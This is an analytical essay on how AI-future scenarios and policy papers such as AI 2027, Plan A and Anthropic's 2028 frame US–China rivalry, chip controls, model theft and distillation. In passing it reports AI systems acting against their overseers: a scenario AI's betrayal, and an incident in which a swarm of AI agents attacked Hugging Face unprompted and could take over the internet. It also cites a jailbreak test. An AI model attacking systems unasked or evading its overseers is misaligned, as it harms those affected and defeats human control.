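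Choosing the most likely event at each step also excludes shocks that are individually unlikely. One reader wrote an alternative scenario in which a market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay advanced AI. The AI Futures Project answered that this could well happen, but that it had left out such shocks because each was less likely than not. If three independent shocks each have a 30 percent chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent, yet a story made of the most likely steps would include none of them.

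A scenario could leave out a US–China agreement in the same way, since authors who gave one a 30 percent chance would still write a story without it. The lack of a workable deal in *AI 2027* is therefore weak evidence that its authors considered a deal hopeless. But readers can't see what odds the authors gave a deal, and the story would look the same if they had put them at 3 percent.

### Why China steals only one model

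The team worked out the theft in some detail. An insider with administrator credentials, who may be willing, coerced or unaware, gives the attackers access to about 25 servers. Each server leaks around 4 percent of a file of roughly 3 terabytes. At just under one gigabyte per second, each piece leaves the data centre in a couple of minutes, and the active part of the operation takes less than two hours. These details make the theft more technically believable, but they aren't evidence about whether China would want to attempt it.

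The authors were much less sure how many times China would succeed. In an online discussion, a reader called it naive to think that China could steal model weights only once or twice. A member of the team replied that a further theft, of Agent-3 or Agent-4, was very plausible and that the choice had been "a toss up" when they wrote the story. They settled on one theft partly because OpenBrain and the American government could quickly make another attempt slower and harder, and partly because China was only two or three months behind and so had less to gain. A reviewer of the draft guessed that China would probably have stolen again.

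The authors were undecided between one theft and several, however, and nobody in that exchange suggested a version in which China steals nothing. Their uncertainty therefore did not concern the disputed premise that China steals at all. The same team member said the team had explored sabotage less fully and had assumed that the two countries' efforts would roughly cancel out. He thought sabotage could slow both projects considerably if attacking turned out to be easier than defending. A different assumption about cyberattacks might therefore have produced a much slower race between the two countries.

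### Racing as the cause of the disaster

The authors' second defence is the plot. In the race ending, the United States refuses to stop and is destroyed along with everyone else. Because the authors considered this the most plausible ending, they were in effect telling American readers that racing China would probably lead to extinction. In a note where the story branches, they say they disagree with many of the choices in both endings and that their policy recommendations will be quite different from either.

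This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the authors want a race, but it is less convincing to critics who worry about what readers do with the story.

Saffron Huang, who works on the societal impacts of AI, raised that worry soon after publication. She argued that the authors' credentials and confident narrative make the events seem inevitable, especially to people who have not thought much about AI, and that the authors bury their hope for a different outcome in a footnote. In a conversation with Jessica on the Reboot podcast episode *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, she said that forecasters with a large audience help shape the future they predict, and that these forecasters focus readers on one precise path while admitting that their margins of error are enormous.

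Huang is a little unfair about the disclaimer. The authors say in the main text of their introduction that the scenario is not a recommendation, and they repeat this later. But her argument does not depend on where the disclaimer appears, because a reader can accept that the authors dislike the story and still come away believing that China will steal the next important model.

Jessica applies the same argument to rivalry between countries. If officials start out believing that another country is hostile and wants to escalate, they will interpret whatever it does to fit that belief. They will then feel compelled to respond in ways that cause further escalation. She thinks something like this happened early in the Cold War.

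According to Huang, Kokotajlo replied to her that his team did not want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, but did not expect to have that much influence. He said the team would present a positive vision and policy recommendations later, and these would make more sense to people who understood where events were heading by default. He also said that no responsible people were in charge, so a broad public conversation was better than trying to get a few powerful people to use their influence behind the scenes.

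Huang thought this made sense but that Kokotajlo probably underrated his influence. The readership figures support her view. The AI Futures Project reported almost a million visitors to its website within a few weeks, and Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a later interview with Kokotajlo, say millions of people have read the scenario. Expecting little influence is a poor defence with that many readers, although a large readership doesn't prove that the scenario changed policy.

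Huang also asked why the team had not waited to publish the scenario and the recommendations together. The scenario circulated for fifteen months before the recommendations appeared.

There is also some tension between calling the scenario a forecast and calling it a warning, because a warning succeeds if the predicted events don't happen. It can be both if readers understand the story as what will happen unless somebody intervenes, but they then need to see where intervention would help. Jessica wanted the authors to mark the critical tipping points and explain what a government or company could have done at each one. *AI 2027* has one obvious tipping point, the committee's vote on Agent-4, and the Chinese offers of arms control could have been another.

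### The April 2025 replies

In its April 2025 round-up of reactions, the AI Futures Project responded to several objections about China. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained thought the team had underestimated the chance of China matching or overtaking the United States. The team acknowledged that many people shared his doubt, and promised a blog post defending its prediction that the United States would stay ahead. It also listed Harms's objection that China would not clearly fall behind and then "wake up".

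They called many of Harms's points good, but their short reply did not address China's intentions. Instead, they defended giving the scenario a single leading American company. Most industries have a technological leader, they wrote, and an intelligence explosion would be so fast that a few months' lead would become a large gap in capability.

The round-up therefore covers whether the forecast is right, but not the charge that presenting AI as a contest with China does harm.

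One of the authors' remarks gives the critics some support. When Harms doubted that the Trump administration would have sensible AI policies, the authors cited its recent move to keep Nvidia's H20 chips from China as a sign that it sometimes took advice from smart people. They evidently approved of at least one measure for holding China back, so they were not neutral observers of the competition they were forecasting. But this doesn't commit them to a race, since a government can restrict chip sales and negotiate at the same time.

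### The terms of Plan A

The recommendations appeared in July 2026 as *AI 2040: Plan A*. The AI Futures Project calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction", but considers it plausible enough to aim for. In the scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Scott Alexander explains the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He contributed some of the writing but is not a co-author, and he says his account is unofficial. The story begins in a world much like the one in *AI 2027*, heading for a poorly controlled intelligence explosion. This time the authors stipulate that America makes only good choices. Every other country behaves as it naturally would, including trying to thwart America when it has a reason to.

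American officials in the story conclude that they cannot control events while the race continues. Their analysts warn that if the United States slows down alone, China will carry on and gain a dangerous advantage. The President therefore proposes that the two countries regulate AI jointly, and China agrees. Because neither country trusts the other, the authors want a "trustless" deal, one that works even if each side expects the other to cheat whenever it can.

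The deal starts with new chips. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, can design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. The main manufacturers include TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. The two governments tell all these companies to supply only licensed customers, and send inspectors to make sure they obey.

The governments also have to find the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres the size of small cities, which are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as power plants produce. Investigators trace the rest through the manufacturers' customer records. The plan's authors estimate that this would locate 98.5 percent of existing chips.

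Once the governments have found the chips, they move them to licensed data centres, and each country can send auditors to inspect the other's centres. Monitoring equipment shows both sides what the chips are doing, and the auditors check it for tampering. Alexander says this technology would take one or two years to prepare.

The two countries then agree on a ceiling for AI capabilities, which they raise together, at the same rate. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek continue to train models below the ceiling, and people around the world can use these models. Progress speeds up in the early 2030s, then pauses in the middle of the decade, when AI reaches about the level of the most brilliant humans. Researchers use these systems, under heavy guard, to work on making more powerful AI safe.

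Each government also gains the power to shut down the other's AI. The authors call this mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the United States, for its part, puts almost all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips need encrypted messages from China to keep running. If either country breaks the deal, the other can cripple the violator's computing power but loses its own.

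Plan A is a slowdown only compared with an intelligence explosion. Rodriguez and Cox say the economy in the scenario roughly doubles every year and only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s.

Such rapid growth could itself start another arms race. Alexander imagines the American economy growing by 150 percent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 percent. The ratio of the American economy to the Chinese one would then rise by 25 percent a year (2.5 / 2 = 1.25), reaching about nine times its starting value after ten years (1.25¹⁰ ≈ 9.3). To prevent this, the countries confine AI-assisted growth to special economic zones that all of them monitor.

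### Why China would agree

Alexander gives two reasons for China to accept a deal. Its leaders would share many of America's fears, because AI would be advancing too fast, disrupting society and possibly threatening human survival. They would also be losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve their position.

The second reason depends on the same premise as the theft in *AI 2027*. China steals in that scenario because it is behind, and it negotiates in the other for the same reason. Anyone who doubts that China will be behind therefore has reason to doubt the deal as well.

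A critic makes this argument in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*. The critic puts America's lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and is unsure whether it will grow or shrink. China leads in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and many other technologies. The critic doubts that such a confident country would decide within a few years that it needed one of the most invasive agreements in history, even if it did need one. The critic also suspects the authors are assuming that Chinese leaders will come to share their view of AI, and says that *AI 2027* based predictions on a similar assumption.

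One of the plan's authors agreed that their argument would be much weaker if China caught up, or did not realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. But the author said America would then have more reason to want a deal, because the country that is falling behind usually has more to gain from one. The critic accepted this reply.

Whichever country is ahead would still have to be persuaded to accept a deal. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A wins over China by offering it access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and eventually a place near the technological frontier. These are the concessions Washington would be least likely to accept. But a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like a way to use technology to contain China.

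Friedman's objection is hard to answer from within the scenario, because the authors assume that America acts wisely. They explain why signing would be in China's interests, but their assumption means they don't have to explain how a president would persuade Congress or the public to help Chinese companies catch up. In *AI 2027*, American leaders twice miss a chance at a deal that would have required much smaller concessions.

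### Planning for a rival that cheats

Plan A assumes, as a worst case, that China has hidden the 1.5 percent of chips that inspectors might miss and is using them to train the most dangerous military AI it can. It also assumes that China must suspect the United States of doing the same. By its calculation, a secret project of this size would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion that gave its owner a decisive advantage. This is one reason it gives for finishing the work within a decade or two.

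The estimate is so long because a secret project would have very little computing power. In one branch of the plan, it has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip. That is a quarter of one percent of the world's total, which is about 200 million at the start of 2029.

The plan meant to avert the ending of *AI 2027* retains the suspicion that runs through the scenario. A critic who thinks mistrust starts races could object that a treaty designed to guard against cheating keeps officials thinking about it. But such a treaty also reduces how much the two governments need to trust each other, by an amount that is simple to calculate.

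In the assurance game described earlier, a government should hold back only if *p*, the probability that its rival holds back, is at least 2/3. The game can keep the same payoffs but add inspectors, who have a probability *q* of catching a cheat early enough for the other side to respond. When they catch one in time, both countries end up racing and each get a payoff of 2.

Holding back is now worth 4*p* + 2*q*(1 − *p*), and racing is worth (3 − *q*)*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Holding back is at least as good when *p* ≥ (2 − 2*q*)/(3 − *q*). If inspectors catch half of all cheating in time, the threshold falls from 2/3 to 0.4. If they catch 90 percent, it falls below 0.1, so a government can hold back even if it is almost certain that its rival would like to cheat.

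Inspections can help even in the prisoner's dilemma, where racing alone is worth 5. The condition then becomes *p* ≥ 2(1 − *q*)/(1 + *q*). No level of trust is enough when *q* is below 1/3, but when *q* is 0.9, a government needs only about an 11 percent chance that its rival will hold back. These payoffs are illustrative, but they suggest that designing a treaty with cheating in mind is compatible with wanting cooperation, if the inspections work.

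Several people disputed that condition in the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement. One argued that each country could always gain power from an AI more capable than the treaty allowed, and so would always have an incentive to defect. Governments that were more afraid of AI, the commenter said, would set a lower ceiling and then cheat on that. Another replied that countries sometimes honour their commitments even when it is not in their immediate interest.

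A third commenter doubted that either government would want a covert project, because governments frightened enough to sign such a deal would be afraid of the AI itself. The commenter preferred destroying the most advanced chip factories and the machines that equip them, so that if the treaty broke down, everyone would need many years to resume the race. One of the plan's authors thought this might be as good as Plan A or better. But he worried that 100,000 hidden chips, which would give little advantage under Plan A, might matter a great deal in a world that had dismantled most of its computing industry.

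Ideas are harder to inspect than chips. The same commenter imagined an Indian company finding a training method that makes its models smarter. An overworked American agency, with 200 staff handling complaints about issues ranging from bias to ocean data centres' effects on fish, takes months to notice, and by then other companies have copied the method. Plan A requires companies to publish their research, partly to discourage them from investing in discoveries that rivals could immediately use. According to another commenter, Romeo, one of the plan's authors, has accepted that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress will have to come from regulation.

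### What American critics made of the bargain

Much of the American reaction had little to do with whether the authors were hawks. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander says one of the most common objections was that tracking chips would create an Orwellian dystopia. He compares this to a story about a Washington insider who would suggest a regulatory framework he thought was obvious, and technology people would insist that enforcing it would take a world dictatorship.

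The critic in *Is it Actually a Deal?* worries more specifically that monitored data centres would give governments physical access to what people ask AI and what it answers, in a future where most of the economy runs on AI. The plan includes privacy protections, but nothing forces governments to respect them the way mutual destruction forces them to respect the treaty. One of the plan's authors replied that it would still work with far more private use of AI. He also thought surveillance would be worse under most alternatives.

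Forethought, a research organisation, is more worried about what would happen if the deal collapsed. Plan A slows algorithmic progress but lets the world keep building chips. If the deal broke down, someone could use the accumulated chips to set off a much faster intelligence explosion. How much this matters depends on how dangerous the world would be without a deal. If an intelligence explosion already had a 99 percent chance of killing everyone, making it 100 times faster could hardly make things worse. But if the risk was 10 percent, and a shortage of computing power would have prevented an explosion, a failed deal could greatly increase the danger. Forethought says the authors know about this problem, which is why mutually assured compute destruction is so central to their plan.

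That arrangement is also the weakest part of the plan as an answer to critics of race framing, because it gives the two governments new reasons to fear each other. *Is it Actually a Deal?* complains that the authors explain in detail how each country could destroy the other's computing power, but say almost nothing about how the two would settle disagreements before resorting to that. In an episode set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while people use it. Chinese regulators think the technique is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The President calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi finally agrees to a ban in both countries.

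The critic says that governments normally sign agreements to avoid settling disputes by brute force, citing the World Trade Organization's procedures as an example. One of the plan's authors replied that he would welcome a better system, but that openness about research combined with the threat of mutual destruction would still be a big improvement on the present.

The critic was not persuaded, arguing that if China came to depend less on AI chips than America did, it might gain by triggering the destruction of both countries' computing power. Chinese leaders might also fear that an unstable American president would trigger it for no good reason. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, but no comparable signal would show that an AI project had become dangerous. Each government would have to rely on experts who disagree, while its rival could shut down much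 of its economy.

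## The case for keeping theft and rivalry at the centre

Plan A would have the United States give up much of its lead over China in return for a treaty that both countries can check. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, instead asks the American government to extend that lead first and talk to China from that position. It makes this case in *2028* (2026), a policy paper built around two short scenarios. ThePrint's *Anthropic paints two pictures of AI in 2028* (2026) noted that the paper came out on May 14, while President Trump was visiting China.

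In these scenarios, Chinese companies keep up by distilling American models and using American chips despite export controls, not by stealing model weights. Which future arrives depends on whether Washington stops them. Anthropic is also openly advocating a policy, so it can't defend itself as the AI Futures Project did, by saying it was only making a prediction.

### Two versions of 2028

Anthropic expects that by 2028 AI will amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center". It thinks computing power will largely decide who leads, because a company with more chips can run more experiments and find more ways to improve its algorithms. Once AI does much of the research, this advantage grows faster. Anthropic cites one analysis in which Huawei produces 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

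On this account, Chinese companies should be falling behind. Anthropic gives two reasons why they have stayed within several months of the American frontier. The first is that they smuggle in chips or rent them in foreign data centres. American law does not prevent the renting because it covers the sale of chips, not remote access. The second is that they open thousands of fraudulent accounts with American AI companies to distil those companies' models.

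In the future Anthropic prefers, Washington has closed both routes. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China does not match a model released in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to set rules for AI and strengthen their computer defences. Most of the world runs on American AI, and Chinese companies sell to a small group of autocracies.

In the other future, Washington has left the gaps open or loosened its controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up for this by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces. Its hackers gain more access to critical infrastructure abroad. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, adequate AI across poorer countries, using older chips that China can spare because its companies have American ones.

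The bad future is therefore close to the present situation continued for two years. Anthropic would count the result as a failure even if China didn't overtake the United States. To avoid this outcome, Anthropic asks for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, penalties for distillation and government support for exporting American AI.

### How much danger the copying creates

Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* makes the most detailed argument for acting against distillation. American companies spend heavily on training and recover the money through subscriptions and usage fees. A rival that copies a model's abilities and gives the result away undercuts them. Copying also weakens export controls, because a company that can't buy enough chips can still acquire some of the abilities that others used such chips to develop. The copied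 model may lack the original's safeguards, and Chinese policy gives the armed forces access to commercial technology.

Others stress how widely copied models can spread. *China's AI Heist*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, describes a new contest over open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Some now run on laptops and phones without sending data to a remote server. An American company can't recall a model from someone's laptop by closing a fraudulent account. A September commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned that Chinese open-weight models threaten the returns on American investment through theft as well as ordinary competition (CNAS, 2026).

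Private defences have not solved the problem. When Anthropic bans a network's accounts, new ones replace them within hours, and the companies behind them pay almost nothing for being caught. Just Security therefore proposes raising the cost in three phases:

- The Commerce Department would restrict exports to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, with an exception for discussions of AI safety.
- The President would declare a national emergency over the copying, bar American cloud companies from supplying these developers with computing power for training, and sanction individuals who ran the campaigns.
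- If the copying continued, the government would block the companies' property and transactions and penalise foreign firms that helped them.

At each phase, Washington would say what the companies had to do to get the restrictions lifted. The plan could still provoke China into limiting exports of critical minerals. Outsiders also have difficulty telling how much a particular distillation campaign improved a model, so the government might impose heavy penalties without knowing how much of the American lead they protected.

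Critics point out that Anthropic would profit from the policies it recommends. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, makes a related complaint about a later essay by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. Karpf notes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to go public, while advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the industry should regulate itself.

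Anthropic's interest affects the evidence as well as the policy, because outsiders rely heavily on the company's account of the copying it detected on its own servers. But accusations also come from the White House, which says Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model with banned American chips and illicitly obtained data, according to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

Anthropic had faced the charge of self-interest before. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused it of spreading fear to influence regulation. In January, Amodei rejected this, describing Anthropic as a "policy actor" that argues for the same positions with every political camp. His reply concerned domestic regulation and is a weaker defence against the complaint about China,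 because safety rules would bind Anthropic too, whereas chip controls mainly hold back its foreign competitors.

A harder objection for Anthropic is that copying could be widespread without being decisive. Stefan Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But in *The Race to What?* (2026), he calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances would stop mattering.

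Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, offers historical evidence for the same doubt in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Anthropic says an army could field a new AI capability within weeks. Ding's research found that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He also doubts that China would adopt AI faster than the United States, since Chinese businesses use cloud computing at about half the American rate. Ding acknowledges that AI could spread faster than electricity did. But after a country steals or distils a model, its army and businesses still have to reorganise to use it.

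### What silence would hide

Playing down Chinese theft could mislead readers about what it takes to build advanced AI. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, with a reported training cost of about $6 million. Just Security recounts that the release set off a debate about whether China had found a fundamentally better way to build AI. Anyone who took the figure at face value could conclude that chips mattered little and export controls had failed. If distillation supplied part of the performance, the figure left out much of the model's development cost.

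Daniel Remler, a former State Department adviser now at CNAS, argues that silence also hides risks in the models themselves. In *Red Lines* (2026), he says Western researchers concentrate so heavily on American systems that they give Chinese developers "a free pass". By June 2026, the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, all of them late. He wants one within 72 hours of each release. Anthropic cites a government test in which a common method of jailbreaking, or getting round a model's safeguards, led a DeepSeek model to comply with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

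Yet Remler rejects the race framing. He thinks ranking the two countries makes officials complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. A Chinese model that can run a cyberattack unaided is dangerous whether or not an American model is better at it. His position is no softer on China, since he believes the Communist Party treats AI as a tool for control at home and power abroad. But it lets officials assess what a Chinese model can do without asking who is winning. Just Security similarly advises Washington to base each penalty on documented conduct rather than strategic rivalry.

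A scenario writer could do the same. The argument against staying silent about theft justifies including it in the story, but the theft does not have to set off a race.

Fraudulent accounts are not acceptable, but readers who learn only about Chinese copying will also get a false picture of how the industry works. Alvin Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society who spent 35 years building technology businesses in China, says most AI companies distil their own models and one another's. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, he writes that the American company Cursor presented a coding model as its own after adapting it from one of Moonshot's. Moonshot had released that model for download, so this was not the same as evading a ban with false accounts. Ding adds that Anthropic recently paid $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had pirated half a million books, which makes its complaints about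 copying awkward.

### Strength before negotiation

Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and thinks they would go best if the United States had a large lead. It argues that when companies are closely matched, they release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A large lead would relieve that pressure and give Washington leverage to win Beijing's cooperation.

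However, influencing Chinese safety practices is easier than securing a treaty. Chinese engineers might adopt a good American safety test whatever the balance of power, because they don't want their own models to misbehave. A treaty would require their government to accept limits on its most advanced AI, and it has little reason to do so if the limits keep it permanently behind.

Ding argues in ChinAI that tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation, especially if monitoring technology built into AI chips proves useful to governments for verifying an agreement. If the controls drive China to build its own supply chain, American inspectors will also know the designs of fewer chips. Ding accepts that the benefits might outweigh this drawback, but says Anthropic should acknowledge it.

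He also questions whether a longer lead would make AI safer. He quotes research by Armstrong and colleagues in which having more competing teams increases the danger when AI capability is low but reduces it when capability is higher. This is only indirect evidence, because the research concerns the number of teams and not how far ahead the leader is.

Anthropic's urgency comes from its expectation that it will look back on 2026 as the year when America could pull away from China. Ding observes that in January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and that the date has now moved to 2028. He jokes that it always keeps slipping. He argues that if transformative AI took a decade or more to affect national power, controls would look less attractive, because China would have time to build its own chip industry.

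One commenter objected that Ding hardly considers the possibility of very rapid progress. This looked more likely by September, when Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. Amodei has a stake in the matter, and even if his report is accurate, faster progress would weaken Ding's joke about dates more than Ding's evidence that armies and businesses adopt technology slowly.

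Graylin, writing about Washington's strategy rather than Anthropic's paper, makes a different argument against the idea of a deadline. Like the Lawfare critique, he says AI development has no finish line at which one country wins for good. America's nuclear monopoly, for example, lasted four years. Anthropic agrees that there is no finish line and says that calling the competition a race can mislead people. But it also hopes to "lock in" a lead that compounds, which would leave China little chance of catching up and might look to Beijing much like losing a race.

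Graylin believes American officials see the contest as a prisoner's dilemma. In the simplest version of that game, the players choose once and can't communicate. The United States and China have watched each other's conduct for years, and Graylin argues that in a repeated game a government does best to start by cooperating and then copy its rival's last move. (This strategy does well in many repeated games, though not in all of them.)

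Graylin proposes a stag hunt instead, which has the same structure as the assurance game described earlier. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. In Graylin's version, the stag is superintelligence and the hares are practical AI for factories, hospitals and developing countries. He thinks the United States is pursuing the stag alone while China collects hares. He wants both countries to concentrate on hares for now and pursue the stag together once they understand the risks.

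Anthropic could reply that the stag hunt analogy assumes its conclusion. In a stag hunt, nobody can catch the stag alone, but Anthropic thinks American companies can build transformative AI without China. If they can, the United States is not wasting its effort. Graylin grants that competition over national security looks more like a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and that export controls might gain time in a war. His point about repetition is harder to dismiss, because Chinese leaders will remember today's controls when an American government asks them for restraint.

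Graylin also says the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while the United States was tightening its controls. Anthropic puts the gap at several months and blames loopholes for keeping it small. A narrow gap is consistent with both explanations, but if Washington closed the loopholes, Anthropic expects the gap to widen, while Graylin expects Chinese companies to find substitutes sooner.

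Others see no reason to wait for a longer lead. Before a US–China dialogue in September, the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, urged the two governments to share their fears of losing control of AI and to begin discussing how to moderate its speed. It did not expect a treaty, but thought it would be foolish not to try. In January, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had called cooperation on safety standards "vitally needed", according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026).

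### Amodei's call to slow down

At the Davos event where Hassabis made that remark, Amodei said AI companies could not slow down because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. But in September he wrote that they must slow down, citing the recent acceleration and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

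Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make each new model safe, but he does not propose halting training. Companies would give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic committed to doing at once. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

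Amodei describes four levels of coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. One level is a speed limit on AI that improves itself, modelled on the Cold War talks that capped American and Soviet missiles. He considers a global pause unlikely. In the meantime, he wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the means he favours: limits on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft and action against distillation.

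These are largely the policies of the May paper, and simple arithmetic shows how they fit with slowing down. Suppose American companies are *L* months ahead and slow to a fraction *s* of their normal speed, while Chinese companies keep going at full speed. The lead then lasts *L*/(1 − *s*) months. If the Americans work at half speed, an 18-month lead lasts 36 months. They make 18 months' worth of progress in that time, which gains them 18 months for safety work. The delay they gain is always *L*, however much they slow down.

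Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability. That is almost exactly the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants to lock in. On these assumptions, the United States could use the lead it won in the May scenario to exercise the caution he asks for in September.

The calculation assumes that China's pace does not depend on America's. If Chinese companies rely heavily on distillation, as Anthropic says, they will have less to copy when American companies slow down. The American lead would then last longer, and Anthropic would have less reason to fear that China would overtake a slower United States.

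Amodei's view of how much a lead can achieve did change between May and September. The May paper attributes the temptation to cut corners to pressure from China, but the Hugging Face attack came from the agents of a leading American company. Even in Anthropic's preferred version of 2028, several American developers compete at the frontier, and a 24-month lead over China would not stop them from hurrying one another. Evaluators and an agreement among companies address that problem.

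The two texts are therefore consistent as a strategy for the United States, but harder to reconcile as an offer to China, which would have to accept limits on its AI while Washington worked to keep it as far behind as possible. The New Indian Express criticises the September essay for spending three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing safety incidents with Beijing. The newspaper applies a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the leader may pause while the country behind sprints to catch up. In that model, the country behind stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, but cutting its supply of chips does not make it stop.

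The newspaper also doubts the missile analogy, because a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Lorenzo Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, objects to the language. His letter to *The Straits Times*, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, says Amodei can't expect China to negotiate after calling it a "grave danger". Falcucci cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a shared threat, though he notes that it did not examine political leaders. He thinks the arguments for export controls may be sound, but he would put the two countries' common vulnerability first.

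Amodei has not softened either half of his position. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) reported that he told CBS News he has "a hawkish position on China". In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) again called for coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He welcomed a new US–China hotline for reporting AI incidents, but called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because, in his view, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

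Peter Salib proposes a different way to negotiate from strength. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), he argues that Beijing will never accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington should use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal on the pace of AI. The threat works only if the United States is willing to withdraw it once China agrees. Anthropic describes its lead as something to defend and extend, and Amodei has not yet said how much of it he would trade for Chinese restraint.

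## How readers and officials in China and elsewhere have responded

Critics of theft-centred scenarios worry about readers in Beijing as well as Washington. Evidence of how people in China have reacted is patchy, though one small study traces how *AI 2027* reached Chinese readers. Chinese officials, newspapers and scholars have said far more about American accusations against real companies. Those accusations share with the scenario the idea that China keeps up by taking what others have built.

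### The first Chinese versions of *AI 2027*

*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, a study posted on LessWrong soon after the scenario came out, covers nine items from April 4 to 7, 2025. Its authors searched Chinese news sites, video platforms, forums and blogs, and used an AI research tool to look for anything they had missed. They then compared each item with the English original.

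| Item | What it kept of the rivalry with China | Known reach |
|---|---|---|
| Article by New Intelligence Era on WeChat, Sina Finance and The Paper | Nothing in its timeline | Unknown |
| Discussion on Zhihu | Users argued about it openly | 155,480 views |
| Video walkthrough on Bilibili | Most of the early plot | 105 views |
| Subtitled interview clip on Bilibili | Nothing; the clip ends before the part on China | 844 views |
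| Weibo post from an account linked to Peking University | A brief mention of the race | Unknown |
| Liu Wei's personal blog | The theft, the centralised research and the Chinese AI's betrayal | Unknown |
| Juejin post calling the scenario science fiction | The race, the theft and Taiwan | 24 views |
| Tencent News post by Liu Pangpang | One line about China waking up | One like, one comment |
| Post on the blog Yumiok | Nothing | Unknown |

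New Intelligence Era published its article less than a day after *AI 2027* appeared, and two mainstream sites then carried it. Its headline was that superintelligence would take over the world in 2027 and turn humans into NPCs, or video game background characters. The article's timeline skips from early to late 2026, omitting "China Wakes Up", and then to March 2027, omitting the theft. It also dates Agent-2's creation to March 2027, although in the original Chinese spies have already stolen the model by then.

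Gyges complained that a thriller about China drowned out the warning about unsafe AI. New Intelligence Era's version has the opposite problem. It warns that by December 2027 humans will have only months left to control their future, but it includes no rival whose progress explains why nobody stops developing AI. Along with China's theft, it leaves out the General Secretary's offer of a treaty to pause development.

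Writers on smaller platforms kept more of the scenario. Liu Wei described Chinese intelligence stealing model weights, though he referred to China by a nickname, "East Big". The study suggests that he lives abroad, because he blogs on WordPress, which is difficult to maintain from mainland China. It also suggests that the label "science fiction" gave a writer on Juejin cover to discuss theft and Taiwan.

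Some of these fuller accounts left out one of the two endings. Liu Wei followed the race branch as far as October 2027 but omitted the slowdown, so that audience heard only about doom. The Bilibili presenter covered the slowdown without its protests against the Chinese government and told viewers to look up the race ending themselves, so they heard only about an American victory. Kokotajlo and colleagues rely on the contrast between the endings when they say that their story warns against racing, so neither audience saw their main defence. The Juejin post summarised both endings but had only 24 viewers.

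Liu Pangpang told his readers that the scenario was scaremongering but worth a look. When he reached the line about China fully awakening in mid-2026, he asked whether the Chinese hadn't already woken up. The study treats this as a joke about the public rather than a clue to government policy.

### Complaints of bias on Zhihu

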